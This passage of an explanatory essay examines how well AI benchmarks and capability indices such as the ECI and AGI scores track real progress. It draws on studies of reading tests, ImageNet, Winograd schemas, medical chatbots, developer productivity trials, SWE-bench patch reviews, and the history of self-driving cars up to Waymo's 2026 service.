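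Small differences between models' scores mean little. Lee reported a score of 164 for Fable 5.1, two points lower than in October. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can move a model's score even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian statistical model in 2026. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

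The evidence that progress has sped up is good but not conclusive. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, but when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time. A set of benchmarks weighted toward reasoning would also exaggerate the gains of models designed to reason.

### From two passes to ten

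Suppose a list has ten benchmarks, each with a human baseline of 50%, so AI passes a benchmark once its capability reaches the benchmark's difficulty. Two are easy, with difficulties of 100 and 120 on the ECI scale. The other eight have difficulties from 150 to 157, one point apart.

| Capability of the best AI | Benchmarks passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 20% |
| 149 | 2 | 20% |
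| 153 | 6 | 60% |
| 157 | 10 | 100% |
| 190 | 10 | 100% |

The share of benchmarks solved stays at 20% while capability rises from 120 to 149, which would take about two years at 14 points a year. It then rises to 100% over the next eight points, or about seven months. Further gains in capability don't change it, so AI at 157 and AI at 190 get the same result.

A forecaster using the count would have seen two years of stagnation and then a sudden jump, although progress was steady throughout. The scores are less misleading than the count. If each benchmark has a slope of 0.1 per point, the average score on the eight harder ones rises only from 39% to 59% as AI passes all of them.

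Benchmarks tend to be similar in difficulty because builders aim for tasks slightly beyond current models. The number of unsolved benchmarks can therefore drop suddenly, and a common factor behind the scores makes these drops larger. If abilities were unrelated, AI would reach the benchmarks' baselines at scattered times, but when one ability drives all the scores, AI reaches the baselines of similarly difficult benchmarks at about the same time. The correlation between scores supports counting benchmarks, but it also makes the count an unreliable measure of how fast AI is improving.

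### Capability has no natural unit

The ECI avoids these jumps, but distances on its scale depend on the curve it assumes between capability and benchmark scores. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. Someone might reasonably think the last few points are much harder to earn than this implies, or much easier.

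Benchmark scores can't show whether AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially. Suppose we replace each capability C with e^C, do the same with each difficulty, and adjust the curve to match. The new formula predicts exactly the same scores, but a capability that rose by one unit a year on the old scale is multiplied by about 2.7 each year on the new one.

Two popular charts of AI progress differ in this way. The ECI frontier is a straight line, while METR's time horizon grows exponentially. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. On that basis, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase. Readers may conclude that progress is steady from the ECI chart and explosive from METR's, though both charts describe much the same models.

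Comparisons that use only the order of models avoid the problem. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scores about the same as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That would hold on any scale that kept the models in the same order. Claims that AI improved twice as much this year as last, or is 90% of the way to AGI, depend on the scale. The ECI also can't support the second claim, because no score on it marks AGI.

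### Tasks that nobody has tested

A high correlation among tested tasks doesn't establish a correlation with untested ones, because two tasks can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. If benchmark A has a correlation of 0.7 with benchmark B, and B has a correlation of 0.7 with some office task, the correlation between A and the office task can be as low as 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02. For a task nobody has tested, the correlation with B is also unknown.

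Benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to performance on all tasks because benchmark builders favor tasks that are easy to write down and grade. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong common factor in scores partly as a weakness of current testing, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73, a standard formula for correlated measurements implies that they provide only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.73) ≈ 1.3 independent benchmarks. By this estimate, a forecaster who has seen AI pass two of them learns very little from the other eight.

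Burnham suggests looking for a benchmark that tests something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data. He also suspects that benchmarks attract attention mainly when top models do badly on them, which would bias the sample of unusual tests.

Even a strong correlation would show only that better-ranked models do better at the new task. The task could still be too hard for all of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

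### Ten abilities, equally weighted

One way to reduce dependence on existing benchmarks is to start from a theory of which abilities matter. Hendrycks and colleagues based their AGI score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to the score.

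| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The ECI rose from 126 to 150 between these two models, and its largest factor apparently raised everything. Yet three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all on this test. The coarse scoring may have missed smaller gains, but this is direct evidence that a common factor can rise without improvement in important abilities when few benchmarks test them.

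Abilities that go together in people may not go together in AI. Almost any adult who writes well can remember what happened yesterday, so a good score on a writing test is indirect evidence that a person can remember events. GPT-5 scored full marks for reading and writing but zero for storing new memories. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly says that testing AI properly may require measuring a different range of abilities than testing people does.

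### Three ways to average

The AGI score is a simple average, which can hide a very weak ability. The generalized mean makes it possible to choose how much such a weakness counts. For n scores s₁ to sₙ:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/score. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest ability, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

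Suppose an AI scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82%. The geometric mean is 90^0.9 × 10^0.1 = 72%. The harmonic mean is 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 50%. The choice of mean also affects which improvements matter most.

| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 30% | 84% | 81% | 75% |
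| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |

By the arithmetic mean, the developer should perfect the nine strong abilities. By the other two, it should work on the weak one.

Each rule is fair for a different kind of work. The arithmetic mean suits separate tasks, where failing at one doesn't harm the others. If an agency does translation and bookkeeping for different clients, poor bookkeeping doesn't spoil the translations. The arithmetic mean is also fairer when people or tools can make up for a weakness, for example by keeping notes for a model that can't remember.

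The geometric mean suits a job that succeeds only if every stage does, because the chances of success multiply. With nine stages at 90% and one at 10%, the whole job succeeds only 3.9% of the time, the same as if every stage had a 72% chance of success. The harmonic mean suits average speed. Suppose a job has ten parts that each take a person an hour, and AI works at 90% of human speed on nine and 10% on the last. The first nine parts take AI ten hours in total and the last takes another ten, so it finishes in 20 hours instead of ten, which is 50% of human speed.

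The share of benchmarks passed is an arithmetic mean in which every score is either 0 or 1. If AI passes 90 of 100 benchmarks, the arithmetic mean is 90%, but the geometric and harmonic means stay at zero until it passes the last one. All three reach 100% only when AI passes every benchmark, so they would give the same date for AGI by such a test but very different estimates of how near it was beforehand.

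### The coherence-based measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single rule. This lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. In support, the paper notes that 24% is closer than 57% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from 10% to 18% depending on the version. But the two percentages measure different things, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 has since risen above 95%, which a model could reach without being able to store new memories.

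The figure of 24% also depends on how the paper handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its geometric and harmonic means zero, so the paper replaces zeros with one millionth. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish an ability of one millionth from one of 1%, but replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise the figure to about 36%.

A measure this sensitive to the weakest ability can also rise suddenly. The paper considers a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on storing memories. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, but its coherence-based score more than doubles, to about 55%. A forecaster who took GPT-5's 24% to mean AGI was far away could be badly wrong if developers fixed that one weakness.

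The stricter means also depend on how finely the researchers divide abilities. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing combines a perfect score for recognizing speech with zeros for rhythm and musical judgment. If each counted as a separate ability, the stricter means would fall much further. A well-educated but tone-deaf adult's scores would fall too, though few people would say that such a person lacks general intelligence. The stricter means are reasonable for abilities that most work depends on, such as memory, but much less so for every skill on a long list.

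### Scores for newer models

Neither measure covers the latest AI models. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* includes slightly newer models in a second test, which uses 17 ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72%. GPT-5.1's results were much less even, with an arithmetic mean of 58% but a harmonic mean of only 11%, mainly because it scored 1% on a set of contest mathematics problems and 3.5% on a test of reading computer screens.

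The 17 benchmarks include no test of long-term memory storage, the ability that lowered GPT-5's score most, so Gemini 3 Pro's 67% doesn't mean it was nearly three times as close to AGI as GPT-5. Astra's ECI score is 16 points above GPT-5's, but for the same reason nobody can convert that gain into an AGI score without testing the ten abilities again.

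## Experiments that compare test scores with performance in use

An AGI score or a capability index is only as reliable as the test results used to calculate it. People who rely on either one assume that a system with a high score does the corresponding work about as well in practice. Researchers have checked this by changing a test and running the systems again, by giving people an AI system and measuring how well they do with it, and by asking experts to inspect work that had passed an automatic test. Most of these experiments found a gap between test scores and performance in use, but the reasons for it differ.

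Sometimes a system does worse in use than on a test because it could rely on a shortcut, such as a word pattern that gives away the answers only on that test. Sometimes the test left out part of the job, as a written cookery exam leaves out the cooking. And sometimes people use the system badly, for instance by forgetting to mention a symptom when they ask for medical advice. In the first two cases, the system is less able than its score suggests. Misuse doesn't mean the system is less able, but it still delays the benefits. It can become less common as people learn, even if the AI doesn't change.

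### Reading questions with a distracting sentence

Altered tests are the best way to find shortcuts, because they involve no users and keep the task the same. An early example used SQuAD, which has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of text from the paragraph. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

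In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) ended each paragraph with an added sentence that looked relevant but didn't answer the question. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a leading system correctly answered John Elway. When they added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

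The average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36. This drop exaggerates the problem a little, because Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. People's scores also fell under this procedure, from 92.6 to 79.5. When the added sentence was picked at random, people scored 89.2, a loss of about three points, while the systems averaged about 47, a loss of nearly 29.

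The ranking of the systems changed too. The second-best system on the original questions came tenth on the altered ones, and the seventh-best came first. Across all 16 systems, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.45. Because of the shortcut, the original scores didn't show which systems read best or how badly they all read.

This gap counted fully against the systems, but it didn't last. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery. That is a different test, so the result doesn't prove that distracting sentences no longer cause errors, but reading a paragraph was clearly no longer one of AI's main weaknesses.

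### New photographs for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and paid workers to select the correctly labeled ones under the original instructions. Image classifiers scored lower on the new test set than on the original, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

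Accuracy on the 10,000 new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and by the standards of ImageNet's annual competition the loss was worth about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough, came 64th on both lists. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

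By this formula, a model that scores 70% on the old photographs scores 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% on the old ones scores 68.6% on the new ones. A gain of ten points on the old test corresponds to a gain of about eleven on the new one.

Later models lost slightly less on the new photographs than earlier ones did. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test, later models should have lost more, because they came after more years of such tuning. Chance can't explain the drop either, since with 10,000 photographs it would move a score by only about one point. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models' scores matched the original ones almost exactly.

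The old test had therefore left out some of the harder pictures, a mild case of a test missing part of the job. This matters little to a forecaster who extrapolates the trend, because progress on the old test carried over in full to the new photographs. It matters more to a forecaster who counts the human baselines that models have reached, because a drop of 11 points can easily turn a pass into a fail. Researchers would also need a new human baseline to tell whether a model still passes, since people may find the new photographs harder too.

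### Winograd schemas and what passing them meant

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The examiner uses only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right half the time. Levesque expected that a program would need common sense to do better.

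*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems came to do well on a test that two of the researchers had helped create. At a 2016 competition, no system did much better than chance. One system scored 72.5% in May 2019, and another scored 90.1% that November. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

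Several researchers, including Douglas Hofstadter, had warned the Winograd test's creators. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find tricks for one narrow type of sentence. He was right that AI would pass the test without acquiring common sense, but the tricks were less narrow than he predicted. The winning systems were large language models that had learned from ordinary text and were then trained on pronoun problems, and models of the same kind went on to do far more than resolve pronouns. This is why Burnham can count the test among the better signs of coming AGI (Metaculus put a version of it on its checklist), even though its creators call it a failure as a measure of what AI could do in 2019.

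There was also direct evidence of shortcuts. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) collected a much larger set of similar questions and tried to remove those with giveaways. In one discarded question, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak, and the system had to decide who "he" was. A system can get this right by matching the negative word to the less flattering description, without knowing anything about climbing.

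WinoGrande filtered its questions automatically. It used the language model RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained simple classifiers on those numbers and threw out the questions that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time, a few hundred per round. About 12,000 of 47,000 questions remained. The best AI score on these was 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. A model trained on WinoGrande scored 90.1% on the original Winograd schemas.

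The 15-point gap is probably an overestimate of how much the shortcuts had helped. The filter removed questions that were easy for RoBERTa, which was also among the best models tested, so its score would have fallen even if some of those questions were fair. The results also come mostly from one family of models, so they don't show whether the models kept their ranking. Researchers are still making variants, such as *WinoWhat* (2025), which paraphrases WinoGrande's sentences so that a model gains nothing from having seen the exact wording.

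### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Researchers have to recruit people to find out what happens when people use the system, because they can't learn this by changing a test. It is then hard to tell whether the users or the system caused the failures.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what kind of care the person in the scenario needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Doctors had already agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

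When the researchers gave the full scenario straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which would put the control group at about 47% if a third of the chatbot users' answers were right. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the right level of care.

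The transcripts show where the answers got lost.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| At some point in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, scores fell by about 26 points because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the user's answer.

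The users were only partly to blame for these results. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. But patients leave things out with doctors too, and doctors are trained to ask. An exam question supplies all the facts, so it doesn't test whether a model can get them from a patient. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

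The second loss looks more like misuse, because the right condition appeared in the conversation. But the chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and left users to choose among them without the help a good doctor would have given. The users' final lists were 38.7% right, hardly better than the chatbots' suggestions as a whole.

Scores on exam questions were almost no help in predicting these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to user results below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another AI, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

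The experiment took place in late 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether that would help users. They also cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Another study found the same pattern with radiologists.

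### Experienced programmers, with and without AI

A 2025 trial at METR found that AI slowed down programmers, who are better placed than patients to judge an AI's answers. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large public software projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers allowed or forbade AI for each one at random, with equal odds. Because the developers had defined the tasks before this assignment, AI could not improve the result simply by producing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

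Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Earlier experiments with self-contained exercises had found large gains, including one of 56% for writing a simple web server.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. AI did worse in these very large projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had picked up over the years. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Short coding tests leave out all three of these parts of the job. The fourth explanation, over-optimism, is a matter of misuse, since the developers could ignore AI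 on any task but kept using it when it slowed them down. The fifth, their familiarity with the code, reflects a very high human baseline rather than a fault in the AI or in how they used it. The same tools might well have helped someone new to the project.

### Why the trial became harder to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

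| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the original 16 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimate for the original developers went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, so the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) is wrong to describe it as essentially unchanged. However, both of the newer intervals include zero effect.

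METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have 100 one-hour tasks, with AI saving 10% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer submitted only the 70 tasks with small gains, even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of 10%.

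Time had also become harder to measure. Some developers did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so it was unclear how many hours the task had taken. One developer never completed any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This supports METR's suspicion, since developers were holding back tasks of that kind. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change. The direction is more certain, partly because people who turn down paid work to avoid programming by hand presumably benefit from AI, even if it only saves them effort.

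### What maintainers think of code that passes

In an expert review, the AI works without a user, and an expert then decides whether the result is good enough to use. The best example concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 public projects. The AI gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change to the code (a patch) satisfies a set of hidden tests.

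METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted at the time, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how subjective such decisions are. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%.

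Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have accepted only about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models scored 24 points lower on average when maintainers graded the patches. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, so it depends heavily on which project's maintainers are judging.

Some patches failed because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The automatic tests had missed these faults, so the patches were scored as complete. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, a part of the job that the tests didn't cover. Misuse of the models, or at least a poor setup, probably contributed too. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after the first review. For this reason METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

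The gap between automatic tests and maintainers' verdicts matters a good deal for forecasts based on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automatic tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. METR put the figure at about 8 minutes when it used the maintainers' verdicts instead. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the difference equals nine or ten months of progress, which would delay a forecast but not change it drastically. Both figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

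It is much less clear whether the gap was growing. Scores from the maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, but the difference shrank to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release. The blog Entropic Thoughts argued that a flat line fits the later approval rates better than a rising one, and concluded that AI had not become better at programming for over a year, but five models are too few to support that conclusion. Approval rates also don't capture some of the progress in METR's breakdown, where many patches went from failing the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to having only stylistic faults with Claude 4 Opus.

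### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified had other flaws, and some of them made AI look worse than it was. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

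That makes 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was almost no room left for legitimate improvement.

Models could score higher if they had memorized the answers. The problems and solutions are public, so contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data) is hard to avoid. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case its reasoning referred to a later version of the software, where the developers had added the setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for details of the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

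Remembered answers make a score overstate a system's ability, while faulty tests make it understate that ability by rejecting good work. Faulty tests also cast some doubt on METR's 24-point gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. It made this assumption after a small check found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 problems. If wrong rejections are as common as OpenAI's audit suggests, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

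OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. By that estimate, at least 10 of the best model's 80 points came from broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete solution passes, but on others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement.

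### Whether the gap narrowed in 2026

AI's effect on programmers' speed probably did improve. The best estimate for the same developers went from a slowdown to a speedup within about a year, and the problems with the second trial mostly make the gains look smaller. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues for a much larger effect at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa infers that AI coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. The inference also depends on a line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which the maintainers' complaints about verbose patches give some reason to doubt.

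Company records suggest that developers who use AI leave some of the work to other people. *Vibe Coding* reports data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes at the companies may explain some of this. The results do fit the reviews of SWE-bench patches, in which code that passed the tests still left work for the maintainers.

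There is less evidence on whether maintainers would now accept more of AI's work, because the newest model METR tested dates from 2025. Benchmark builders have begun to test directly whether AI's work is acceptable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark of difficult problems from public projects that scores each solution against a weighted list of requirements for an acceptable patch. A solution gets zero if it misses any essential requirement or if the AI looked up the answer online. A high score on a test like this would be better evidence of usefulness than a high score on SWE-bench Verified was.

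Some of the gap between test scores and performance in use remained outside programming trials in November, when every model in Hong's test at Epoch AI fell short of the standard for an employee.

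## What happened in driving, radiology and office work after the tests were passed

Experiments like these last a few months and compare a few tools. Driving and radiology have much longer records, because computer systems did well on early tests in both fields years before many people could use these systems. Office work has a shorter record, but the same AI models score very differently on two benchmarks built from real jobs.

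### A minivan that steered itself across America

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that a computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The team had built the vehicle and its software in about four months for less than $20,000. Jochem recalls these details in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015).

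The 98.2% figure refers only to steering. The Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* notes that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. The software found the middle of the lane from markings, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) adds that the researchers had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, and sometimes because of shadows or a low sun.

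Pomerleau remembered that when their system had just steered 98% of the way across a continent, he and his colleagues expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, between 2005 and 2015. The forecast was cautious given that result, but it was still too early.

### From the desert to the city

The next well-known test had no human driver. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert by itself in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered 7.5 miles (DARPA 2014). Desert tracks are harder to follow than highways, but the lack of a driver also mattered. When the minivan could not handle the road, a researcher took over and the trip continued. If a vehicle has a 98.2% chance of handling each mile without help, independently of the other miles, it has only an 8% chance of completing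 all 142.

Only 18 months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007, six of 11 teams finished DARPA's Urban Challenge, in which vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other moving cars in a staged city. DARPA regards that race as proof that autonomous city driving was possible.

| Year | Test or service | Result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Minivan, Pittsburgh to San Diego | Steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles | Accelerated, braked and took the wheel on hard stretches |
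| 2004 | DARPA desert race, 142 miles | Nobody finished; the best vehicle went 7.5 miles | Nothing |
| 2005 | DARPA desert race, 132 miles | Five vehicles finished | Nothing |
| 2007 | DARPA race in a staged city | Six of 11 teams finished | Nothing |
| 2015 | Delphi car, San Francisco to New York | Drove itself for 99% of 3,400 miles | Took over in very tricky situations |
| September 2026 | Waymo's driverless taxis in California | 1.53 million rides in a month | Helped remotely about four times per 100 rides |

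Forecasts from this period were mostly too optimistic. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, according to Electronic Design. In 2014, DARPA's examples of military progress were still development projects. Many car and technology executives predicted that autonomous cars would be widespread long before now, and some of their companies, such as Cruise, have since given up.

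In 2015, the parts supplier Delphi sent a car across the country that drove itself 99% of the time. Human drivers took over only in situations such as construction zones, according to Durbin (2015). The 1995 figure covered steering alone, so the difference of less than one percentage point between the two figures does not measure the progress made in those 20 years.

That year Pomerleau also predicted that commercially available autonomous vehicles were probably five or ten years away. He was right about taxis, since Waymo was selling about a million driverless rides a month in California by September 2025. Nobody yet sells a car that can drive unsupervised on all roads.

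### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American robotaxi service. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It served 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 by mid-November. It completed 50% more rides in California in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

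Waymo compared 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars in five metropolitan areas with human driving and found 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, a difference of 841 crashes. This implies that Waymo had about 185 such crashes, or one per 1.5 million miles, and that human drivers would have had about 1,026, or one per 260,000 miles. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common.

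These figures come from the company, and its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The rate of collisions of any kind, which California counts separately, has also been falling. Waymo reported 201 such collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or six per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters of comparable data.

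A good safety record doesn't prove that the cars drive as well as people in every respect, since a car can avoid crashes by stopping. Waymo's remote staff had to help a stopped car 161,824 times in California that quarter, about once every 206 miles. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, argued in 2025 that robotaxi companies had partly moved the human driver to somewhere passengers can't see. This is partly true, but a person who helps about once every 206 miles does far less than one who drives all of them.

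### The construction zones that remained

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them because its cars had driven into closed work zones. Its June recall report to the federal government described more than a dozen such cases, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Service resumed at the end of July.

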